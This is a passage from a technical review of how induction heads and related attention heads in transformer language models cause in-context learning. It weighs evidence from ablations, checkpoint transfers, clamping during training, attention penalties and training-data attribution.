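agreement = d · (losses with the head ablated − normal losses)

With three tokens, d might be (−0.6, −0.8, 0), meaning that the first two became easier to predict during the window. If ablating a head changes the three losses by +0.5, +0.7 and +0.1, the agreement is −0.30 − 0.56 + 0 = −0.86. A negative number means that removing the head undoes what the model learned in the window. Olsson and colleagues found negative agreement for induction heads. This result ties the heads to the change more closely than a drop in the score does, because the predictions that get worse are the ones that had improved.

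Even so, this measure can pick out a head that had nothing to do with the rise. In the six-layer model without MLPs, one head that is not an induction head has a similar effect when ablated, but it develops only in the second half of training, after 5 billion tokens, long after the rise has ended. Olsson and colleagues list this head as an unexplained curiosity. The implementation claim is at least partly true of it late in training, although the formation claim is false for the original rise.

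The evidence is weaker for small models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues are confident that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in these models, but they rate the evidence that the heads contribute most of it as only medium. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, so the heads' contributions are no longer additive and the effect of removing one head is harder to interpret. Oddly, the effects are much less concentrated in a few heads in the four-layer model with MLPs than in the other models, and the six-layer model has one induction head whose removal changes the score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

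"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its six full-scale models. The compute needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so going from 13 million to 13 billion parameters multiplies it by about 10,000. For these models, the paper's argument relies on timing, examples of what individual heads do, and the similarity to small models.

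Ablating a head could hurt performance for reasons other than the function the head is named after. Redwood Research tested this in two-layer models without MLPs, as Adam Scherlis describes in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood replaced the attention of particular heads with a simple rule and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablation this avoided. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches avoided about 65%, and including matches of two tokens in a row avoided another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore comes from attention that these rules do not describe.

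### Few-shot tasks in two larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score and mean-ablated the top 1% and the top 3%, which is about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, so that differences in importance between layers could not explain the results.

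The tasks used meaningless labels, such as "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to learn from the examples what each label stood for. In the repetition task, a sequence such as "X H X H" is labeled "Foo" and a random sequence "Bar". In the word-pair tasks, a fruit followed by an animal might be labeled "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". The table gives accuracy in percent. Prompts contained ten examples for two-label tasks and twenty for four-label tasks.

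| Task | Model | Intact | Top 1% induction | Random 1% | Top 3% induction | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, two labels | Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repetition, two labels | InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels | Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, two labels | InternLM2-20B | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
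| Word pairs, four labels | Llama-3-8B | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Word pairs, four labels | InternLM2-20B | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

On the repetition task, where chance is 50%, the intact Llama-3-8B scores 41.3 points above chance. Ablating about ten induction heads removes 77% of that margin, while ablating the same number of random heads removes 13%. The effect varies a lot between tasks. With two labels and ten examples, Llama-3-8B's performance on word pairs hardly drops until 3% of the heads are ablated.

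Crosbie and Shutova also tested whether the heads matter specifically because of induction. They left the heads in place but blocked the attention pattern that defines induction, in which each token attends to tokens that followed similar ones earlier. Blocking this pattern in 3% of the heads gave 58.7% accuracy on the repetition task in Llama-3-8B, somewhat better than ablating the same heads. In InternLM2-20B it gave 61.2%, worse than the 72.5% after full ablation. Part of the reason may be that a blocked head must still attend to other tokens and can output something misleading, while a mean-ablated head outputs only an average.

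At the end of the prompt, where the model has to give a label, the block prevents a head from attending to any of the earlier labels. This would impair any head that depends on reading those labels, whatever it does with them afterwards, so the block is less specific than it sounds.

For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured the gain in accuracy from giving a model ten examples instead of none. When the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences, ablating the top 1% of heads reduced Llama-3-8B's gain by 63.8%, while ablating random heads reduced it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task the gain fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. On hate speech detection, ablating induction heads did not have a clearly larger effect than ablating random ones.

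They selected heads by attention alone and acknowledge that this is only a proxy for induction. This method can pick out heads that do not copy. Şahin and colleagues found that two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model made the right token less likely on repeated sequences. A head chosen for its prefix matching might also do something else that helps with few-shot tasks.

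### Induction heads compared with function-vector heads

Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested that possibility in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 other tasks to measure accuracy, with ten examples in each prompt.

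Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly separate groups. If each group is defined as the top 2% of heads by its own score, the two share no heads in seven of the twelve models and overlap by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the scores are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and vice versa. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some heads that carry information about the task.

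Yin and Steinhardt first mean-ablated the 1% to 20% of heads with the highest induction or function-vector scores, or the same number of random heads. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads lowered it further still. The difference between induction and function-vector heads grew with model size. They then repeated the experiment but spared any induction head that was also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

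On the in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues used, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as model size increased. Much of the apparent conflict between the papers therefore comes from using the same name for two measures. Induction heads can be responsible for much of the fall in loss from the 50th to the 500th token without being responsible for few-shot accuracy.

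This doesn't completely settle the comparison. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, so ranking heads by it already selects those that affect few-shot accuracy, even if the final test uses different tasks. Sparing the heads that score high on both induction and function-vector measures also leaves open which of their two functions was useful. If such a head contributes through induction, the experiment leaves that contribution out of induction's measured effect.

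Differences between the tasks may also explain some of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the right label nearly always appears among the examples, so fetching a label from a similar example is useful. Yin and Steinhardt say the right answers in their tasks are absent from the prompt, so copying would help less. A fair comparison would run the second experiment, with heads of both kinds spared, on the Foo and Bar tasks in Llama-3-8B.

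### Heads that change their role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also measured both scores at eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appear around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appear around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and their scores keep rising until training ends. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve at about the same time as induction heads appear and then rises gradually.

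The heads that matter most for few-shot accuracy in the finished model seem to have taken on their function long after accuracy began to rise. If the dates are right, those heads cannot have started the rise by acting as function-vector heads, though they may well be responsible for the later improvement. Those dates are less certain than they look, because the function-vector score depends on the rest of the model. A head could already carry information about the task at 5 billion tokens and still get a low score because no later component can turn that information into the right answer.

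Many heads that become function-vector heads have high induction scores early in training. These scores then fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a stepping stone, a simple way to use examples that some heads later replace with a better one. If so, early induction heads are a cause of few-shot ability, even though the finished model hardly needs induction heads for few-shot tasks.

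The evidence for this is correlational, because nobody prevented heads from learning induction to see whether they would still become function-vector heads. A head in the middle layers might learn induction first because induction is easy, and become a function-vector head later because it is well placed to collect information from the examples. In that case, it would become a function-vector head even if induction were blocked. Some function-vector heads never have a high induction score, so not every head needs to learn induction first.

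Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether these heads combine induction with other functions, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They think this explanation fits the evidence less well, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduces performance. They suggest testing it further by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues later did something similar by reducing the incentive to copy.

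### Why a small effect can mislead

If ablating the circuit's heads causes a large drop in performance, and ablating random heads causes a much smaller one, that is fairly good evidence that the model was using the circuit's heads. A small drop is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because other components may make up for the loss. The clearest case of this self-repair is the backup name-mover heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

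Suppose that the regular name-movers add 3.0 to a logit difference of 3.5, and that the backups add 2.2 once the regular heads are gone (the numbers are invented):

measured drop = 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8

Judging by the drop, the name-movers account for 23% of the logit difference. In the normal run they provide 86% of it.

A model can compensate for a removed head even if it has no backup head. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads normally lower the logit of the correct name. Removing the name-mover heads makes that name less favoured, so the copy-suppression heads lower its logit less, and the logit difference falls by less than the name-movers had added. Layer normalisation can have a similar effect, as Olsson and colleagues point out. If two heads push the final vector in the same direction, removing one makes the vector shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges the other's contribution. An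 MLP that normally uses the output of two heads might also work reasonably well with only one.

One remedy is to ablate the heads together with their possible replacements. This requires some idea of which heads those are, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and 487,344 possible groups of three. Singh and colleagues (2024) found redundant induction heads in small networks, so the problem isn't limited to name-movers. Another remedy is to hold all later components at their values from the normal run and measure only what the heads add directly to the logits, which is 3.0 in the invented example.

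Ablation changes the backup heads' outputs but not their weights, so the two figures measure different things. The implementation claim could refer to either, so it is best to report both.

Backup heads also provide little evidence about the necessity claim. They react without further training because the finished model already contains them. If the regular name-movers had never formed, the backups might have become the regular ones, or they might not have formed either, if training produced them only because regular name-movers were already there.

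Ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance. Olsson and colleagues note that removing a head with no meaningful role may still disrupt an MLP by shifting its inputs. Removing heads at random gives a rough estimate of this general damage. In Llama-3-8B, removing a random 3% of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task by 11.6 points, so some of the 39.8 points lost when the induction heads were removed may not be due to induction.

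### Moving parts from one checkpoint to another

Combining parts from two checkpoints tests the formation claim more directly than ablation does. Researchers can transfer either weights or activations. A head whose weights are transferred must compute its output from the receiving model's activations, whereas transferred activations already contain the other model's result. Putting a late name-mover's output into an early checkpoint could therefore make the early model output "Mary" even if no part of that model could identify which name to copy.

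Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues swapped layers by transferring weights. Repeating this at many checkpoints can show when a part became good enough for the rest of the model to use.

Şahin and colleagues transferred activations to study where prefix matching comes from. They took an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters at step 5,000, when layer 4 contained previous-token heads but neither that layer nor any earlier one had strong prefix-matching heads. They put the output of layer 4 into the same model before any training and measured the attention of the later heads on repeated random sequences. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

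Heads with untrained weights can therefore show attention slightly like induction, as long as the information from earlier layers is there. Because random weights differ, some heads will by chance attend slightly more to a position whose content resembles the current token. If that position contains a record of the previous token, the result is weak prefix matching. The three heads with the highest scores after the transfer were also among the top five in the model at the end of training. Three heads drawn at random from the later layers would all be in the top five only about once in 10,000 draws, so the starting weights seem to influence which heads become induction heads.

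The effect is small, however. In the trained model, 12 of the 128 heads reach scores above 0.8 at some point, and the rise from 0.076 to 0.122 covers only about 6% of the distance to that level, so the rest has to come from training. The transfer also included the rest of layer 4's output, such as its MLP's contribution, so it doesn't isolate the previous-token heads. The experiment supports the idea that previous-token heads help induction heads form, but it measured attention, not performance, so it can't show that either kind of head made performance rise.

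Even if transferring heads between checkpoints improved task performance, it would not show how those heads developed during training. Suppose a researcher put the function-vector heads of a finished Pythia model into a checkpoint at 1 billion tokens and few-shot accuracy rose. This would not show that many of them had first been induction heads, or whether that stage was needed, because the transfer skips the training between the two checkpoints.

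A failed transfer could mean that the early model lacks a part, or just that it encodes the information differently. Training the hybrid briefly could help distinguish these cases, since adapting to a different format might take fewer steps than building a missing part. But this training would also change the transferred heads, and the rest of the model would adapt to them.

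## Changing the heads while the model learns

The necessity and timing claims both depend on how the rest of the model would have trained if the heads had been different, which researchers can't determine from saved checkpoints. They test these claims by changing the heads, or what the heads can compute, and then letting training run, so that other components can adjust and perhaps do what the heads would have done. Most of the models in these experiments are very small.

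### Giving every head the previous token

Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer architecture so that an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In their "smeared key" models, each head has one extra number, α, which training adjusts like any other weight. The head mixes the key at each position j with the key at the position before it:

new key at j = σ(α) × key at j + (1 − σ(α)) × key at j − 1

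The function σ converts α into a number between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 0.2 and a text contains "Mrs Dursley", the new key at "Dursley" is mostly the key for "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, its query can match that key. The head then copies "Dursley", because smearing changes the keys but not the values. One head can therefore do what usually takes two heads in different layers.

If induction heads produce most of the in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the sudden rise that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models might show it sooner than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, deeper models should gain part of their in-context learning early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning appeared in the one-layer models and came earlier than usual in models with two or more layers.

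The one-layer result is more informative than a comparison between ordinary one-layer and two-layer models, which differ in many ways. A one-layer model has the same components and almost the same number of weights with or without smeared keys. The result also counts against the idea that in-context learning rises because the model learns to compose layers in general, since a one-layer model has only one attention layer. The result for deeper models supports the timing claim, because performance improved sooner when induction heads were easier to form.

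But smeared keys help with every computation that uses the previous token, not just induction. After the word "said", for example, a head could attend to words that follow "Mr" or "Mrs" and raise their logits. This isn't induction, because "said" need not have occurred before. The head would have more names to draw on at the 500th token than at the 50th, so the in-context learning score would rise. The exclusion condition therefore fails. The experiment is good evidence that easy access to the previous token makes in-context learning appear earlier, but weaker evidence that induction heads are the reason. Ablating the heads with high prefix-matching scores in the smeared models during the early rise would test this. If most of the gain disappeared, the other uses of the previous token would matter little.

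Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads as the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning and allow that larger models may also use other mechanisms. They rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where smearing makes less difference.

### An induction head made of three numbers

Smearing makes induction easier without limiting what else the model can learn. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) instead prevented the model from learning anything except an induction head. Their model reads N item-label pairs, then sees one of the items again and has to give its label. It has two attention layers with one head each, a final linear layer and no MLPs. Each layer's output goes into its own part of the vector instead of being added to a shared total.

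If each item is a list of 32 numbers, this model has 28,672 weights. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can move them in only 19 directions, provided that all weights start at zero, each update averages over all possible inputs, and the data favour no particular direction. A direction here is a fixed pattern across many weights, and a single number records how far the model has moved along it. Only three of these 19 numbers become large during training:

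| Number | What it controls |
|---|---|
| α | How strongly each label attends to the item just before it |
| β | How strongly the final item attends to the label that has picked up a matching item |
| γ | How strongly the model outputs the label it has retrieved |

Here α acts as a previous-token head, and β and γ together act as an induction head. Muşat and colleagues then trained the model again with the other 16 numbers fixed at zero. The loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly sooner. In this model, then, the induction circuit is sufficient for the drop in loss, and changes elsewhere in the model don't help it form.

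This does not test the necessity claim, for which one would have to block α, β or γ. Their equations make it possible to work out what would happen, at least for a simplified version in which the final item always comes from the last pair. The share of attention that goes to the right label is:

share = s / (s + 2N − 1), where s = exp[β × e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)]

If β stays at zero, s is 1 and the model attends equally to everything. With 16 pairs, the loss then can't fall below 97% of its starting value. If γ stays at zero, the loss doesn't fall at all. Blocking α has a milder effect, because even an untrained first layer gives each label a faint trace of its item, which a large enough β can use. For the right label to get 90% of the attention, β has to reach about 5.6 if the first layer attends perfectly and about 175 if it learns nothing. The necessity claim therefore holds for β and γ in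 this model, but not for the previous-token part, which only makes the task much easier.

The equations also suggest why smeared keys make in-context learning emerge earlier. Muşat and colleagues prove that γ grows first, in a time proportional to N. β and then α follow, in times proportional to N². That exponent is close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured in their key-value task. β grows slowly because the untrained first layer supplies little of the information its growth depends on. With 16 pairs, a first layer that attended perfectly from the start would make β grow 31 times as fast at that stage. Smeared keys supply much the same information as that layer would, without training.

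It is doubtful how far this applies to language models. The model has only one head per layer, so no other head can take over. The task has only one good solution, so the model has nothing else to learn that could help the induction head or compete with it. Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a model with two strategies, and there, learning to use stored labels helped form the heads that copying needed. The independence that Muşat and colleagues found may be due to their simple task. The order of formation may also differ in language models, because previous-token attention has many uses in natural text and could form well before the rest. The three-part solution is probably not an artifact of their architecture, because they also trained a more standard two-layer transformer from random weights on a similar task, and it learned the same three-part structure.

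### Clamping one part of the circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested which part of an induction circuit delays the others by giving a model perfect versions of some parts from the first step of training. As in the 2025 study of two competing strategies, the model has two attention layers and has to label a handwritten character from two labelled examples. This model has eight heads in each layer, and the task uses 50 characters and five labels. The characters' labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can succeed only by copying from the examples.

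Accuracy first settles at about 50%. By then the model has learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one is correct. The loss stays flat for a long time, then drops sharply, and accuracy reaches 99.99%. During the drop, second-layer heads start to attend more to the correct label than to the other.

Clamping means replacing a component's activations at every training step with those a perfect version would produce, while training adjusts everything else. Making the same replacement in saved checkpoints gives different results, because the other parts of those checkpoints developed alongside the imperfect component. Singh and colleagues found that copying still seemed to appear suddenly when they perfected the attention pattern in checkpoints from an ordinary run, but that the model learned copying smoothly when they clamped the pattern from the start of training.

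A small calculation shows why clamping can have this effect. Singh and colleagues use three vectors that the model has to learn together, but three ordinary numbers behave similarly. Let the model's output be a × b × c, with a target of 1, and let training reduce the squared error. Then

rate of change of a = b × c × (1 − a × b × c)

and the same holds for b and c with the letters exchanged. If all three start at 0.1, each grows at a rate of only about 0.01, because its growth depends on the other two. Clamping a number means setting it to its final value of 1 from the start.

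| Numbers left to learn | Output at the start | Time until the output reaches 0.125 | Time until it reaches 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.001 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Two | 0.01 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| One | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.2 |

When there are three numbers to learn, the output stays below an eighth of its target for 85% of the time and then rises sharply, whereas with one number it rises fastest at first and gradually slows down. A long plateau followed by a sharp drop in loss is therefore a sign that several parts depend on each other to learn. Clamping parts until the plateau disappears shows how many of these parts there are.

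Singh and colleagues applied this to the circuit that uses head 3 of the second layer, the strongest of the eight.

| What the clamp supplies | What the model still has to learn | How the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token in one first-layer head | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | A drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
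| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth curve |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth curve |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden drop. The first records in each position what came before it, the second matches the final image to that record, and the third copies the label to the output. Copying can also cause the delay before the drop, though earlier work had mostly treated it as the easy part. When they increased the number of possible labels, the model took longer to learn copying, and the drop came later.

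These results support the timing claim for each subcircuit. In this model, each subcircuit forms faster when the others are further along, so supplying any one of the three in full speeds up the whole circuit. The results also show that the timing of task performance need not depend only on the slowest subcircuit. If it did, speeding up the ones that finish early would make no difference.

Singh and colleagues also tried imperfect clamps while letting the other second-layer heads learn. They fixed one head's attention so that, for instance, 70% went to the correct label and 30% to the other. The loss fell quickly and smoothly when the clamped head was accurate, and more slowly when it was less accurate. When the head attended equally to both labels, it was useless, and the usual plateau and drop returned as other heads learned the task. This graded effect is better evidence for the timing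 claim than a single comparison would be, because performance depended on how accurate the head was, not just on whether the researchers had intervened.

The sudden drop also occurs when the second layer has only one active head. The summed effect of many gradually developing heads, which is how Barez and colleagues explain the drop, therefore can't be the whole explanation. With only one active head, the drop's sharpness must come from the interaction between the three subcircuits.

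Clamping also has side effects. Singh and colleagues supplied the whole previous-token step by separating information that a normal model mixes together in one vector, and this separation makes the remaining task somewhat easier. When they forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower. Only three of those heads are previous-token heads in the ordinary model. The other five matter for copying, since removing their output from the trained model while restoring the second layer's attention reduces accuracy to 34%. Forcing heads to attend to the previous token can therefore stop them from doing something else the model needs.

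Fixing weights instead of activations causes a different problem. A model given the finished first layer from another run learned much faster when both runs had started from the same random weights. First layers from runs with different starting weights do the same job but encode their results differently, and the second layer has to learn the encoding. Installing finished name-mover heads in a new Pythia run would cause the same problem.

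### Training with a single second-layer head

The same model can be used to test the necessity claim directly. In the trained model, all eight second-layer heads show some induction behaviour. Removing head 3 lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head hardly changes it. Head 3 alone reaches 98%, about as much as the other seven together. Unlike backup name-movers, these heads all contribute in the normal run, but removing one barely lowers accuracy because it is already close to 100%. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping one head and removing all the others, which gives a much better idea of what each head can do. For example, head 2 alone reaches 75%, although removing only that head hardly changes accuracy.

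They then trained eight new models from the same starting weights, each with a different second-layer head active and the other seven switched off throughout. All eight learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full model.

The necessity claim is clearly false for individual heads. Seven of the eight runs did without head 3, and the model learned the task in all seven. No group of seven heads is necessary either. For the formation claim, the strict test is misleading because this is a case of overdetermination. By that test, the claim looks false for head 3 alone, since removing the head from the finished model undoes only about one point of a 50-point rise.

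The claim is much more plausible for the eight heads as a group. None of these runs switched off the whole second layer, so the evidence comes from the architecture. With only first-layer heads, the model would have to label the final image by choosing between two labels that carry no information about the images before them, so its accuracy should stay at about 50%.

Some second-layer head has to tell the two labels apart, but it need not be an induction head in the normal sense. When Singh and colleagues clamped one head so that it attended only to the wrong label, the model still learned quickly. It copied both labels with other heads and used the clamped head to subtract the wrong one. By the usual measure, this head has an induction strength of −1, the lowest possible. Singh and colleagues sometimes saw such "anti-induction" heads develop on their own when there were only two labels.

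The delay in the single-head runs shows that extra heads speed up learning, even if the model can do without them. It is less informative about the timing claim for a particular head. Head 3 learns fastest by itself and develops first in the full model. Head 1 develops second in the full model but is the third slowest by itself, so when it develops depends on which other heads are present. When Singh and colleagues trained head 3 with just one other head, the loss curve was close to that of the full model.

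Switching off only head 3 while the other seven learn would test whether head 3 determines when performance appears. If performance still appeared at nearly the usual time, the timing claim would be false for head 3 but could still be true for the group. Similarly, blocking the particular name-mover heads that formed in an earlier run may have little effect, because other heads could take on the function. A fair test has to prevent every head from taking it on.

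### Penalising attention to grammatical neighbours

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) suppressed a function in this way in a larger model trained on natural text. The model was BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In such models, some heads specialise in grammatical links. For example, when "nests" is hidden in "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds".

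To measure this syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues counted how often the attention weights identify the word that another word grammatically depends on. They tested performance with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. For each curve f, they dated its rise by finding the training step t with the sharpest upward bend:

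bend at t = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If accuracy is 52% at 15,000 steps, 53% at 20,000 and 60% at 25,000, it rises by 1 point and then by 7, so the bend at 20,000 is 7 − 1 = 6. The same rule was applied to both curves. In an ordinary run, syntactic attention rises sharply first, and grammatical accuracy follows. Both changes happen during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

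Chen and colleagues had a reason to doubt that the attention mattered. Across runs with different random seeds, models with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar. To test its role, they added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of γ over all grammatically linked pairs of words)

Here γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. If a short sentence has three links with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and λ is 0.001, the penalty is 0.002. The penalty raises the loss without fixing attention at a particular value, as a clamp would, so how far the model avoids the pattern depends on training. But the penalty applies to every head, so the model can't avoid it by moving the same job to another head.

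When the penalty was on throughout training, neither syntactic attention nor grammatical accuracy rose as it usually does. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs syntactic attention to learn complex grammar. Barez and colleagues describe the same result more cautiously, as a delay. Chen and colleagues analysed only the first 300,000 of a planned million steps, about ten times as long as grammar normally takes to emerge. Their result supports the necessity claim for that period but doesn't show whether the ability would have appeared much later.

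A more serious problem is that the penalty harms the model in general. The suppressed models were worse at filling in hidden words, both early on and in the long run, and a worse language model will probably do worse on BLiMP for that reason alone. Grammatically linked words are also often next to each other, so the penalty discourages attention to neighbouring words that could be useful in other ways, such as for recognising fixed phrases. The exclusion condition is therefore doubtful. A useful control would penalise attention between unlinked words that are equally far apart. If grammar then emerged as usual, the loss of syntactic attention would be a much better explanation than general damage.

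Rewarding syntactic attention improved the loss early in training but made the model worse later. In these models, grammatical accuracy began to rise before syntactic attention plateaued. Perhaps a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention, which would explain why models with more of it were not better at grammar.

Suppression also had an early benefit. In the penalised models, the loss turned sharply at about 6,000 steps, sooner than in ordinary training, and these models were briefly ahead of the others. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with some other useful strategy, which the penalty allows the model to learn sooner. They therefore tried suppressing syntactic attention only at the beginning, setting λ to 0.001 and then to zero. When they removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, the models did better than ordinary ones, even well after grammar had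 emerged in both, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

When the penalty lasted beyond the turn at about 6,000 steps, however, it harmed performance and kept syntactic attention from developing long after the penalty had ended. Removing the penalty during the turn gave the worst results. A temporary block can therefore become a lasting one if the model settles on another strategy in the meantime. This complicates any attempt to test the timing claim by delaying heads. If performance never recovers, the heads may have been necessary, or the delay may have prevented learning that was possible only early in training. Repeating the experiment with several lengths of delay would help distinguish these explanations, since a short enough delay should only postpone performance.

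## Changing the training data to hinder or hasten the heads

Penalising an attention pattern doesn't always remove the behaviour it supports. Şahin and colleagues penalised induction heads by adding the heads' average prefix-matching score to the loss. When they computed the score on random repeated sequences, the model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept copying in ordinary text. When they computed it on the training text, the score fell, but the model could still continue a repeated random sequence. Its heads attended one position past the usual one and read the token to copy from there. When they gave new random weights to any head whose score rose above 0.3, a model with 160 million parameters developed three times as many induction heads as an untreated one.

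As long as copying helps predict the training text, the model tends to learn to copy in one way or another. Several researchers have therefore changed the text, or how much each part of it counts in the loss. Two of these experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, in-context learning rises and falls with the induction heads, but in the other, a model with far fewer strong induction heads does about as well as an ordinary one on many few-shot tasks.

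### Finding the texts that train one head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training texts that most strengthen a given head. (The BERT experiments above are the work of a different Chen.) They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training text counted slightly more. Suppose a text z gets a small extra weight ε in the loss. If the model was at a minimum of the loss, its weights move to a new minimum nearby:

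change in weights ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on z)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves around the minimum, and the sharper the curve, the less the weights move. Multiplying by the rate at which some quantity f changes with the weights gives the influence of the text on f:

influence of z on f = −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

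In most earlier work, f is the loss on a test example, and the gradients are taken over all the model's weights. Chen and colleagues instead define f as how much one head directly raises the correct token's logit on repeated random sequences. They also restrict H and both gradients to that head's weights.

For example, suppose there is a single weight. For each unit increase in the weight, f rises by 2 and the loss on z falls by 3, and the second derivative is 4. The influence is then −2 × 1/4 × (−3) = 1.5. Because the influence is positive, more of this text should strengthen the head.

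The scores are rough, because a model 1% of the way through training is far from a minimum and Chen and colleagues can only approximate H. Even so, the top texts share a recognisable feature, which is heavy repetition. They include XML files, LaTeX, program code, database rows, and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of texts account for up to half of the total influence.

### Delaying and hastening induction heads

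To check the scores, Chen and colleagues retrained the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, using the original settings. For each model, they scored every text in a window around when its strongest induction head forms. For the smallest model, the window was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which covered 1,024,000 texts.

The deletion runs cancelled the gradients from the highest-scoring texts, up to about 10% of those in the window. The duplication runs inserted extra copies of such texts shortly before or during the rise. The smallest model got 100,000 copies at step 900, which at 1,024 texts per batch is about 98 extra updates on text chosen to strengthen the head.

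Deleting the selected texts delayed or weakened the rise in the prefix-matching score, and duplicating them made it come sooner. Deleting or inserting the same number of random texts had neither effect. The pattern was the same for previous-token heads. A stricter control for induction heads used inserted texts that resembled the selected ones in their repeated pairs and triples of tokens, their entropy and their source. These had a smaller effect than the selected texts, so the influence scores reflect more than the presence of repeated pairs.

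Both kinds of run ended at similar head scores, so the chosen texts affect when induction heads form but hardly affect whether they form. The texts aren't necessary, because heads form only a little later without them, although Chen and colleagues describe the deletion runs as showing that they are. The induction score rose even when the team cancelled the gradients from 95% of all the texts in the window. The high-influence texts are also spread evenly through the window, so the heads' sudden rise can't be explained by a sudden supply of repetitive text.

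Induction heads form in all of the runs, so the runs can test the timing claim about performance but not the necessity claim.

For in-context learning, Chen and colleagues used a variant of the score that Olsson and colleagues introduced:

score = loss at the 500th token − average loss over the first 50 tokens

They measured it on Wikipedia articles. A more negative value means more in-context learning. The first few tokens of a text are very hard to predict, so the baseline is higher than the loss at the 50th token alone. The values therefore aren't comparable with the 0.4 nats that Olsson and colleagues found.

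In-context learning was weaker where deleting data had hindered the heads and stronger where duplicating data had hastened them. Chen and colleagues call this "direct causal evidence" of the link between the heads and in-context learning, but concede that hidden confounders remain possible. They plot the shifts as curves without quantifying them, so we can't say how much in-context learning changes with a given change in head score.

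In a related experiment, they had a large language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 texts and write programs that generate more text of the same kind. Inserting this artificial text raised the heads' induction score at the end of the window by 10 to 16% in the four models, from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest.

### What else the same text can train

To get from "the text changed both the heads and performance" to "the heads changed performance", we need the exclusion condition. But there are at least two possible routes from the text to performance:

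repetitive text → induction heads → in-context learning score

repetitive text → other parts of the model → in-context learning score

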